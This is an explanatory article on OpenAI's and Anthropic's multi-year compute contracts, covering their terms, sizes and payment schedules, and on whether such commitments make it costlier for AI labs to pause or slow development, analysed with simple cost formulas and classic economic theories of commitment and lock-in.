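# Multi-year compute purchase commitments and the cost of slowing AI development

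## The contracts, the companies and the sums

Multi-year compute purchase commitments are contracts in which an AI company promises to buy or rent computing capacity over several years. Compute means the chips, servers, data centers and electric power used to train and run AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have signed the largest of these contracts, and some of Anthropic's payments run until 2045. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (November 2026) put the total of signed contracts for AI compute at $1.57 trillion, of which OpenAI had signed for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Microsoft was the next largest buyer, at $70.9 billion.

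These contracts have become a topic in AI safety because many people who worry about more capable AI want its developers to be able to slow down or stop. A company that has promised to pay for compute into the 2030s would still owe money after stopping. People disagree about how much harder that makes stopping, and the answer depends heavily on what the companies have signed.

### What a lab buys, and from whom

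Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, use compute for training and inference. During training, a large cluster of chips runs for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Inference is running the finished model whenever someone uses it. Much of the same hardware can do either. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, which includes training, and less than a third went to serving customers.

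The chips come in several families. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google has tensor processing units (TPUs), which it develops with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon has Trainium. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic uses all of them and has written software that sends each job to a suitable kind. Because the chips differ so much, buyers and sellers usually measure capacity in gigawatts of electric power rather than by counting chips. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* that one gigawatt would run a city the size of San Francisco. An AI data center that draws that much costs more than $50 billion and typically takes two years or more to build.

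AI labs rent most of their compute. OpenAI relies mainly on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three are hyperscalers, companies that run very large general-purpose clouds. Both labs also rent from neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and TensorWave that fill data centers with GPUs and rent them out for AI work.

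Anthropic has recently begun to reduce its dependence on cloud providers. Under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one version of this arrangement, in which a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only for this transaction) buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion of debt for it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has also agreed to fund chip rent through notes of up to $42 billion.

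### What the terms oblige a buyer to do

A take-or-pay contract makes the buyer pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment* (Sean, 2026), an explainer from the finance newsletter Second Order, uses CoreWeave's accounts as an example. Take-or-pay contracts brought in 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Customers typically prepay part of the price, and the average prepayment on active contracts has been 15 to 25 percent of the total. The customer's obligation to pay for unused capacity starts with the contract term, which begins either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity. If the term begins on delivery, a delay in opening the data center also delays that obligation.

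Anthropic's biggest cloud contracts, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, have a similar effect because they set minimum spends that apply “regardless of actual usage”, according to Anthropic's prospectus (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay any shortfall, with some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if the minimum for some period were $10 billion and Anthropic used $7 billion of services, it would owe the other $3 billion too. Such contracts are called non-cancelable, but Anthropic can still leave if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and does not fix the breach.

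Purchase commitment is the broader accounting term for a signed promise to pay for things the seller has not yet delivered. Sean (2026) points out in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that the promise stays off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery. A lab can therefore owe hundreds of billions of dollars that appear only in the notes to its accounts.

Under a lease, a tenant pays rent to use a particular building or set of machines for a fixed term, and the landlord keeps ownership. Large deals of every type tend to be split into tranches, each with its own delivery date and conditions. Anthropic, for example, may drop any tranche of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. An option gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to take more capacity. A letter of intent sets out planned terms and normally leaves both sides free to walk away. Press reports often call all of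 these "deals" and quote the largest number in the document.

### What counts as slowing down

"Slowing AI" can also mean several things. A lab that pauses training stops building more capable models. It may keep selling its existing models, so it still needs compute for inference, but the clusters that were training the next model have to be used for something else or sit idle. A lab that only slows its releases trains on schedule and then holds the new model back, perhaps for testing. Its compute bill stays the same, but it loses the revenue the new model would have earned.

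Growth in a lab's spending can slow without slowing its research. The lab can sign fewer new contracts, or its suppliers can deliver late, while its models keep improving because researchers get more out of the chips they have. A lab may also stop training altogether and save nothing on contracts it has already signed.

### The deals

OpenAI makes no public filings, so outsiders piece its contracts together from suppliers' filings and company announcements. The best known is Stargate, a $500 billion building program that OpenAI announced with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle in January 2025. The part that clearly commits OpenAI to pay is its contract with Oracle, worth $60 billion a year for five years from 2027. OpenAI committed a further $250 billion to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, during its corporate restructuring in October 2025. It signed a $38 billion deal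 with Amazon the following month, and that deal has since grown. AIStockWire puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined commitments to Amazon at $248 billion; subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI.

The agreements with chipmakers work differently. AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom each announced with OpenAI a number of gigawatts to install over several years, and another company may end up operating the chips. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) describes a November 2026 contract under which TensorWave will fill several American data centers with AMD chips and reserve them for OpenAI. The contract falls under OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD, so counting both agreements at full value would count the same chips twice. The Broadcom entry below comes from Fierce Network's *Encyclopedia of AI deals*. Dashes mark figures that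 the listed sources do not give.

| OpenAI's supplier | Date | Capacity | Length | Headline value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (with SoftBank and Oracle) | Jan 2025 | 10 GW goal | 4 years planned | $500bn | Investment plan | Company announcements |
| Oracle | 2025 | 4.5 GW | 5 years from 2027 | $300bn | Signed contract, part of Stargate | AIStockWire; company announcements |
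| Microsoft | Oct 2025 | — | — | $250bn | Signed contract | AIStockWire |
| Amazon | Nov 2025, since enlarged | — | 7 years for the first $38bn | $138bn | Signed contract | AIStockWire; company announcements |
| CoreWeave | Mar–Sept 2025 | — | — | $22.4bn | Signed contract, partly cancelable | AIStockWire; company announcements |
| Cerebras | Jan 2026, since enlarged | 750 MW at first | — | about $20bn | Signed contract, partly cancelable | AIStockWire; company announcements |
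| AMD | Oct 2025 | 6 GW | Deliveries from late 2026 | about $90bn of chip sales (estimate) | Signed agreement, filled in stages | Company announcements |
| Nvidia | Sept 2025 | 10 GW | Deliveries from late 2026 | up to $100bn, to be invested by Nvidia | Letter of intent when announced | Company announcements |
| Broadcom | Oct 2025 | 10 GW | Deliveries from late 2026 | — | Announced collaboration | Fierce Network |
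| TensorWave | Nov 2026 | 457 MW | 6 years | Undisclosed | Signed contract, under the AMD agreement | Dina |

Anthropic's contracts are easier to see because in October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing shows that the headline figures were only a rough guide. Associated Press' *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS* (2026) gave the Amazon commitment announced in April as $100 billion, but the filed minimum is $110.0 billion. The Microsoft commitment was announced as $30 billion, and its filed minimum is $44.9 billion. The filed minimum for Google was lower than earlier reports, at about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years rather than $200 billion over five, though Zinner warns that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. A week later an amendment raised the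 Google minimum to $121.3 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX grew fastest. SpaceX rents out Nvidia chips in data centers it built for Elon Musk's own AI models. The contract started in May at $1.25 billion a month, or up to $45 billion by 2029, and by October Anthropic had added enough capacity to raise the maximum to $120.5 billion. But either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so Anthropic is not obliged to spend the full amount.

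Several capacity figures in the next table come from inter.capital, an investment site, and the AMD entry comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The $125 billion to $150 billion for later TPU deliveries is Anthropic's estimate, and it may cover some of the same chips as the April agreement with Google and Broadcom.

| Anthropic's supplier | Date | Capacity | Length | Headline value | Status | Source |
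|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Figure filed Nov 2026 | — | To July 2033 | at least $121.3bn | Signed contract, minimum spend | Zinner; Rijo |
| Google and Broadcom (TPUs) | Apr 2026 | about 3.5 GW | 2027–2031 | — | Signed agreement | inter.capital |
| Later TPU capacity, Google among the suppliers | Filed Oct 2026 | — | Deliveries 2028–2031 | $125–150bn (estimate) | Commitment; the sum depends on delivery and deployment | Zinner |
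| Amazon (Trainium) | Apr 2026 | up to 5 GW | To April 2036 | at least $110.0bn | Signed contract, minimum spend | Zinner; inter.capital |
| Microsoft | Nov 2025, since enlarged | about 1 GW at first | To May 2033 | at least $44.9bn | Signed contract, minimum spend | Zinner; Parekh |
| SpaceX | May–Oct 2026 | — | Into 2029 | up to $120.5bn | Signed contract, 90-day exit from early 2027 | Zinner |
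| Lambda and Nscale | Aug 2026 | at least 460 MW | 6 years | $80bn | Signed contracts | Parekh |
| AMD | July 2026 | up to 2 GW | — | — | Signed partnership with a ceiling | *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* |
| Fluidstack (Texas, New York) | Nov 2025 | — | — | $50bn | Announced building program | Fierce Network |
| TeraWulf (Kentucky) | — | 401 MW | — | — | Data-center lease | Parekh |
| Anthropic Direct partners | From Sept 2026 | — | 5 years | $125.2bn before interest | Leases and purchase commitments | Forlini |

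### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for OpenAI's compute agreements range from about $730 billion to more than $1 trillion. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* explains the higher figure, which dates from October 2025. Agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave added up to more than 20 gigawatts, and OpenAI executives estimated a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt. The higher figure is therefore an estimate of the cost of building everything announced, including the parts that no contract yet required anyone to buy.

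AIStockWire's $730.4 billion, by contrast, counts only contracts with a dollar value: $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon and $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras. The two totals therefore have little in common beyond Oracle and CoreWeave. Most of the gigawatts behind the trillion came from the Nvidia and AMD agreements, which AIStockWire's total excludes, and OpenAI may never pay for all of those directly. The trillion left out the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, which make up more than half of AIStockWire's figure. A third figure, $750 billion, is OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending through 2030. Although it is close to AIStockWire's total, it includes capacity OpenAI has yet to contract for and leaves out payments due after that. The forecast was $665 billion earlier in the year, and OpenAI can change it again without anyone's consent.

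Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments rose through the autumn, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because better documents came out. In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up public statements and earlier reporting. After the prospectus appeared, Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion for cloud services alone and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Forlini used the same document on the same day to reach a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, adding the estimate for later TPU deliveries to $417 billion of other agreements.

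Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 gives a total of about $900.9 billion. AIStockWire says this is higher than its own figure of $671.5 billion because Anthropic's total includes deals signed after September 30 and an estimated $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet begun. AIStockWire lists data-center leases in a separate table because tenants often resell leased space as cloud capacity, so combining the two could count the same money twice.

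Those reasons do not fully explain the gap. Without the leases, Anthropic's figure falls to $449.7 billion, well below AIStockWire's, so the tracker must include large sums that the company leaves out. These are most likely the ceilings, since AIStockWire counts “up to” amounts in full, and the estimate for later TPU deliveries, which Anthropic kept out of its table of contractual commitments. The two lists overlap, but each has items that the other lacks, so the $900.9 billion total is not simply the $671.5 billion total plus extras.

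Accounting practices add to the confusion. Microsoft includes open purchase orders in its published commitments, as Sean shows, while Amazon leaves out routine orders it could cancel and counts variable-price contracts only at their minimum. Suppliers report the same contracts as backlog (sales signed but not yet delivered). In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Parekh attributed more than half of a $2 trillion backlog at the cloud companies to OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding that backlog to the labs' own commitments would count most of the money twice.

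The amount a lab is bound to pay is smaller than its headline total. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Public documents do not disclose whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it is bound to pay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion depended on conditions or was in contracts that Anthropic had some right to terminate.

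### When the money falls due

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments comes due over many years. Under the schedule in the November amendment, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarizes, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion in total is due before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

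| Period | Anthropic's commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2026 – Sept 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| Oct 2027 – Dec 2030 | about $381bn | about $117bn |
| 2031 – 2045 | about $449bn | about $30bn |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the payments due in the first year. Payments are highest from late 2027 to 2030, when the annual average is about two-thirds higher than in the first year. A lab that decided to slow down in 2027 would still have more than nine-tenths of the payments ahead of it, many of them for unfinished data centers.

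The payments in the later years are probably mostly for leases, because the minimums with Google and Microsoft end in 2033 and the Amazon contract ends in 2036, while some of Anthropic's other agreements last up to twenty years. The schedule is still changing. An amendment from eight days earlier put the first year's payments at $69.8 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reported, and the total at $895.4 billion.

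### Why labs sign before they need the capacity

Construction time is part of the answer. A data center needs a site, a grid connection and permits before anyone can install a chip. *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's buying by Long Yue (龙玥), adds local opposition and component shortages to these obstacles. TensorWave is moving fast by these standards, but it still doesn't expect to complete the capacity that OpenAI ordered in November 2026 until early 2028.

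Builders also want the contract first because they borrow against it. IREN, a neocloud, raised $3.6 billion for a data center on the strength of a five-year contract with Microsoft and paid about 7.1 percent interest. It paid 9.0 percent for deployments whose customers had weaker credit. Both rates come from *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of what different buyers pay for capacity. A contract that the customer cannot easily leave makes a data center cheaper to finance, and without one a lender may not finance it at all.

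Scarcity is a further reason. Anthropic's prospectus calls the market for compute “intensely competitive”, and the company's choice of suppliers in 2026 suggests that it could not get all it wanted from Amazon and Google. In August it placed a six-year, $10 billion order with Volta, a newly launched cloud startup, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. It signed the $35 billion contract with Lambda at about the same time, and Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, described fierce competition for computing power. The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group* concerned a supplier with roots in social media. Anthropic even had to reserve ordinary processors, the kind that run most business software, and agreed to pay the network company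 Akamai $11.6 billion for them, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably still use less than half of all AI compute. This has let the leading labs increase their compute faster than the world total by taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to others. That cannot continue indefinitely. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how fast the world makes chips and builds data centers, and a place in the queue for that capacity will be worth more.

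Cape Fear Advisors compared the price of one megawatt of capacity for one year across contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave charged about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, while IREN's recent three-year contracts brought in more than $20 million. Contracts of five years or longer ranged from $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The comparison is rough because the contracts involve different chips, signing dates and customers, and the sellers do not all measure a megawatt in the same way. But the price gap between short and long contracts is wide enough to remain after substantial corrections.

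Five years of capacity at the long-contract price costs between $48.5 million and $93.5 million per megawatt. Short-term rental at $40 million per megawatt a year would cost as much in about 15 to 28 months. A lab that expects to need the capacity for longer than that saves money by signing for five years, even if it might leave the machines idle for the rest of the term. Labs could therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to give up their freedom to stop. Keeping that freedom costs extra. The bank HSBC estimated that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google, which have a 90-day exit, bring in $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year.

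Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic must order compute years ahead, while its future revenue is still uncertain. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little, but its revenue may not cover the bills if it buys too much. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so it tries to commit to an amount it could still pay for if growth were that low.

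Events in 2026 partly fit that account. The Information reported that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work, took the company by surprise and that it had to scramble for more capacity. A cautious planner would expect to run short in a good year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company named the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations as main causes. If the price gap that Cape Fear Advisors found also applied to Anthropic, the same capacity would have cost roughly $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion under five-year contracts, and the quarter would have ended in profit.

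However, a low-growth case is only as cautious as the forecast behind it, and that forecast changed a lot within a year. In December 2025, the month of Amodei's remarks, Anthropic was telling investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. Eleven months later, it had commitments of $451.6 billion through 2030. The later figure covers an extra year and more kinds of spending, but most of the increase reflects new contracts signed after a year of extraordinary growth. Whether Anthropic could still stay solvent in a bad year depends on how much it raised its low-growth forecast when it signed them.

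## The case that the contracts commit labs to continued scaling

A lab that paused would be choosing a year of low growth while still owing most of its compute bills. According to the lock-in argument, this makes stopping so expensive that signing the contracts in effect commits a lab to keep scaling. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the contracts “force the trajectory”. It notes that Anthropic's suppliers are also among its largest investors, so a pause could set off a contract dispute with the companies that finance it. In *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (Tech Times, June 2026), Eloise Jones argued that a slowdown could disrupt repayment of the loans behind Anthropic's leased chips as well as the lab's own plans. Jones concluded that such financing makes collective restraint “harder with every new data center and chip order”.

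### From fixed bills to more training

The argument is that a lab with fixed compute bills needs fast revenue growth, which requires better models than its rivals have, and those models require more training and compute. To get that compute, the lab signs new contracts, which increase its bills and restart the cycle.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the claim that compute commitments require a lab to grow. In a sentence Herrera and Kahn quote, the company says it must grow its customer base and “expand revenue rapidly” to generate the cash for its commitments. Its customers have committed to much less. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of the compute payments Anthropic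 owes in the year from October. Companies include warnings in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one follows from scheduled payments that will soon exceed Anthropic's current revenue.

The argument that labs need better models to grow depends on how customers choose. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that labs have to earn a profit on what they invest, “which means outpacing competitors”. They also have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

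Mowshowitz also describes something close to a test of how falling behind affects a lab's revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for the company, after a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Seasonal demand and customers' worries about data retention may also have slowed growth, and one quarter is too little to separate these causes. Even at that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. After a few months with less popular models, Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly but did not fall. A pause of a year or two would leave it much further behind, and nobody has observed how customers respond to a gap that large.

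In support of the argument's last step, Epoch AI finds that growth in compute has driven much of the progress in AI so far, and that keeping up the recent pace would take exponentially more capital. Labs also improve their models by finding better methods, so the link between compute and model quality is looser than the argument requires. But finding better methods also takes a great deal of compute, so a lab could not easily keep pace with its rivals if its research clusters stood idle.

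Much of the pressure in these three steps would also fall on a lab that had no long contracts and rented all its chips by the hour. AI stocks fell in September 2026 after the heads of the leading labs called for slower development. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing, even for labs that sincerely want to. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a calculation by the data company PitchBook that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company.

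Anthropic's board can resist pressure from shareholders, but the company must still pay Google what it owes under contract. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. The law also requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. With these protections, the board can let the share price fall, and when the shares began trading in November, Dario Amodei said that the company “will not bend” to business pressure.

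### What a contract adds to the cost of a pause

The effect of a contract can be put in a short formula. Let T be the cost of the compute that a pause would idle. Let r be the recoverable share, the fraction of T that the buyer gets back by cancelling, reselling or reusing the capacity. A buyer without a contract stops renting and saves T. A committed buyer saves only rT. The contract therefore adds

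T − rT = (1 − r)T

to the cost of pausing. If T is $20 billion and r is 0.4, the uncommitted lab saves $20 billion and the committed lab saves $8 billion, so the contract adds $12 billion. With r at 0.9 it would add only $2 billion, and if nothing were recoverable it would add the full $20 billion.

The extra $12 billion prevents a pause only if the lab would otherwise have narrowly chosen one. Suppose a year's pause would cost the lab $50 billion in lost profit, before any saving on compute. After that saving, the net cost is $30 billion without a contract and $42 billion with one. The contract therefore changes the decision only if the lab values the added safety at between $30 billion and $42 billion. A lab that values it at less would keep training even without a contract, and one that values it at more would pause despite having one.

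T covers only the compute that the pause would idle, so Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments is far too large for the formula. That total spans nearly two decades and includes capacity that serves customers. T also depends on the kind of slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that labs improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and says this does not mean halting training. Under that plan most clusters could stay busy, so T might be close to zero.

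The recoverable share, r, is harder to estimate. According to the consultancy BCG, compute contracts differ, prices are opaque, and capacity varies by chip generation, date and location, which makes it hard for a lab to find a buyer for exactly what it has to sell. Price benchmarks and futures contracts for chip rental are beginning to appear. If that market grows, resale will become easier and r will rise.

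The cost of a pause also depends on who else is pausing. A lab that stopped alone in 2026 would have found many companies eager to take its chips. If the leading labs all stopped together, they would offer their idle capacity at the same time, and some of the most likely buyers would be selling too. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) that a firm in distress gets a poor price for specialized assets when the firms best able to use them are also in distress. A coordinated pause would ease each lab's fear of being overtaken, but it could also lower r. In the example, a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise each lab's added cost from $12 billion to $18 billion.

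The formula assumes both buyers pay the same price, but in practice flexible capacity costs more. If it costs twice as much, the uncommitted lab saves $40 billion by pausing while the committed lab still saves $8 billion, and the gap widens to $32 billion. Part of that gap is the premium the uncommitted lab was already paying for the freedom to stop.

### Why the size of the bill is not enough

A cruder version of the argument holds that a lab that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars must keep training to justify the expense. This is a mistake about sunk costs, the costs that no available choice can change. Say a lab owes F whatever it does. Before paying F, it would earn C if it continued and P if it paused. The advantage of continuing is

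(C − F) − (P − F) = C − P,

and F has dropped out. Take a lab that owes $100 billion and would earn $130 billion by continuing or $90 billion by pausing. It ends $30 billion ahead in one case and $10 billion behind in the other, so the bill seems to force it to continue. But continuing is better by $40 billion, and it would be better by exactly $40 billion if the lab owed nothing.

The lab owes the $12 billion in the earlier example whether or not it pauses, and more training would not recover it. The contract makes a pause more expensive by removing a saving, but it does not increase what training earns. An executive may well be right that stopping would save very little, but continuing because the money is already committed is bad reasoning.

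This answer to the lock-in argument works only for a lab that can pay its bills whether or not it pauses. The pausing lab in the example ends $10 billion short, which is harmless if it has the cash or can borrow it. Otherwise it defaults, and may lose its capacity, its credit and control of the company. If that loss is D and a pause raises the chance of default from p to q, the pause has a further expected cost of (q − p)D. If the chance rises from 5 to 25 percent and default would cost $200 billion, the further cost is $40 billion, more than three times the $12 billion from the contract formula. The size of the bill therefore does matter for a lab that might default, because larger fixed payments make it more likely to run out of money when its income falls.

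The financial danger of a pause grows with its length. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that boards “fund the pause”. In this proposal, before approving a launch, boards should have the finance chief model a 90-day delay, find out which computing bills would continue, and check that the delay would not cause a financial crisis. Suppose a lab has $40 billion in cash and fixed bills of $30 billion a year, and its income during a pause would cover half of those bills. It would use less than $4 billion of its cash in 90 days and run out after two years and eight months. Such a lab could afford a delay for more testing, but an open-ended halt would eventually ruin it.

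A lab that depends on new investment has less time. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule* reports an analysis in which OpenAI's cash would turn negative in early 2027 without new capital. Such a lab would get into trouble even if demand only grew more slowly than it assumed when it signed. A pause could easily slow demand growth that much while also making investors reluctant to put in more. Gradient Flow does not expect a sudden default, because a take-or-pay buyer can first try to raise capital, renegotiate or sublet. Each of those lowers q, but a lab that paused would be attempting them just after giving its investors and suppliers a reason to doubt its growth.

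Fixed bills also affect labs with plenty of cash, by making further training look cheap. Once a lab owes the money, another training run costs little beyond staff time and perhaps electricity. Leaving the chips idle can even bring penalties, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research arm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told Mills that the top companies should avoid using their vast computing power to improve models. A contract makes that restraint harder to keep up, because the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the chips.

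Training is "almost free" only if the chips have no other use. With r at 0.4, a lab that trains on $20 billion worth of chips gives up the $8 billion it could have recovered. A run that would earn $10 billion would not justify renting $20 billion of new compute, but it would justify using chips already under contract that would otherwise bring in $8 billion. The contract in effect gives the lab a $12 billion discount on training. The formula adds the same $12 billion to the cost of a pause, so an estimate should count it only once and add the risk of running out of cash separately.

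### Older theories of commitment and lock-in

Economists studied how a purchase can bind its buyer long before anyone bought compute on a large scale. Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by giving up some of their freedom. In one example, a house buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. A seller who can see the bet has reason to believe the buyer will not go higher. The bet works because it is visible and costly to undo, and because it changes what the buyer will want to do later.

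Avinash Dixit applied the idea to factories in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). In his model, an established firm builds capacity before a possible rival decides whether to enter its market. If each unit of output needs $3 of capacity and $2 of labor and materials, a unit costs $5 before the firm builds. Once the firm has paid for the capacity, each further unit costs only $2 until the factory is full. The firm will therefore produce more in competition with the rival than it would if it still had to buy the capacity. A rival that foresees this enters on a smaller scale or stays out.

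Dixit's cost mechanism applies to AI almost unchanged, with the take-or-pay contract in place of the factory. It doesn't depend on the lab's intent, so a lab that signed only to get a lower price still ends up with cheap training runs. The deterrence effect applies less well. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept signing larger contracts, and neither appears to have been deterred by the other's. Rivals also can't tell how firmly OpenAI is bound, because the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are secret. Dixit also assumed that the firm could not recover the cost of the factory, which in this section's terms means an r of zero. A contract with a 90-day exit, like Anthropic's with SpaceX, binds the lab much less.

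Dixit returned to the subject with Robert Pindyck in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a book about when a firm should make an investment it cannot reverse. In their opening example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now has an expected net value of $600. Waiting a year, and building only if the price goes up, is worth $773. The option to wait is therefore worth $173, and a firm that builds today gives it up. If the firm could sell the factory back at full cost, it would have no reason to wait.

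A lab that signs for compute years ahead gives up the same kind of option. It agrees to pay before it knows how its next models will behave, and the lower r is, the more of the option it loses. Dixit and Pindyck recognized that a firm that waits may lose the opportunity to a competitor, and the shortage of compute creates this risk for labs. Their work also helps explain why a firm might keep operating through a bad period, as when the owner of a copper mine keeps digging at a loss because closing and reopening cost money. A lab that stopped training might lose researchers and its place in the queue for chips, and would have to weigh those losses against any savings.

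Investing in stages preserves some of the option to stop. Epoch AI compares a single thousandfold increase in compute with a series of tenfold increases, which let the investor decide at each stage whether to continue. Contracts divided into tranches can offer a similar choice if the buyer has a right to refuse the later ones. Epoch AI also observes that lead times lengthen as projects grow. A lab may then have to order its next stage before it has seen the results of the last, which makes the chance to decide much less valuable.

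These theories describe decision-makers who ignore sunk costs, but real people often do not. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw found that people put more money into a failing investment when they were responsible for it. He had 240 undergraduates play a financial officer at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would receive $10 million for research, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen. After being told that the chosen division had done well or badly, the students decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. Those who had made the choice themselves and then seen it fail gave the division about $13 million, while the other groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million on average.

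The sunk-cost argument can therefore predict what labs will do even if it is bad advice. The executives who would have to order a pause often signed the contracts themselves, and pausing might look like admitting that they had bought too much. But Staw's students were spending imaginary money, and the effect appeared after bad results. Anthropic signed most of its commitments while its revenue was growing rapidly. The experiment is more relevant to a lab whose revenue disappoints than to one that is thriving and finds a dangerous capability in its next model.

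W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models lock-in across a whole industry rather than within a single firm. Adopters arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. If an adopter's natural preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, a lead of more than 20 adopters for the other technology outweighs the preference. Once early chance events put either technology that far ahead, everyone chooses it from then on, even if the other would have served them better in the long run.

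AI has some of these increasing returns. Revenue from a popular model pays for the compute that trains its successor, and chips, software and engineers' skills have developed around large-scale training. But Arthur's model explains why an industry sticks with one technology, not why it would have to advance at a particular speed. A lab could stay with large models on Nvidia chips for a decade while training new ones half as often.

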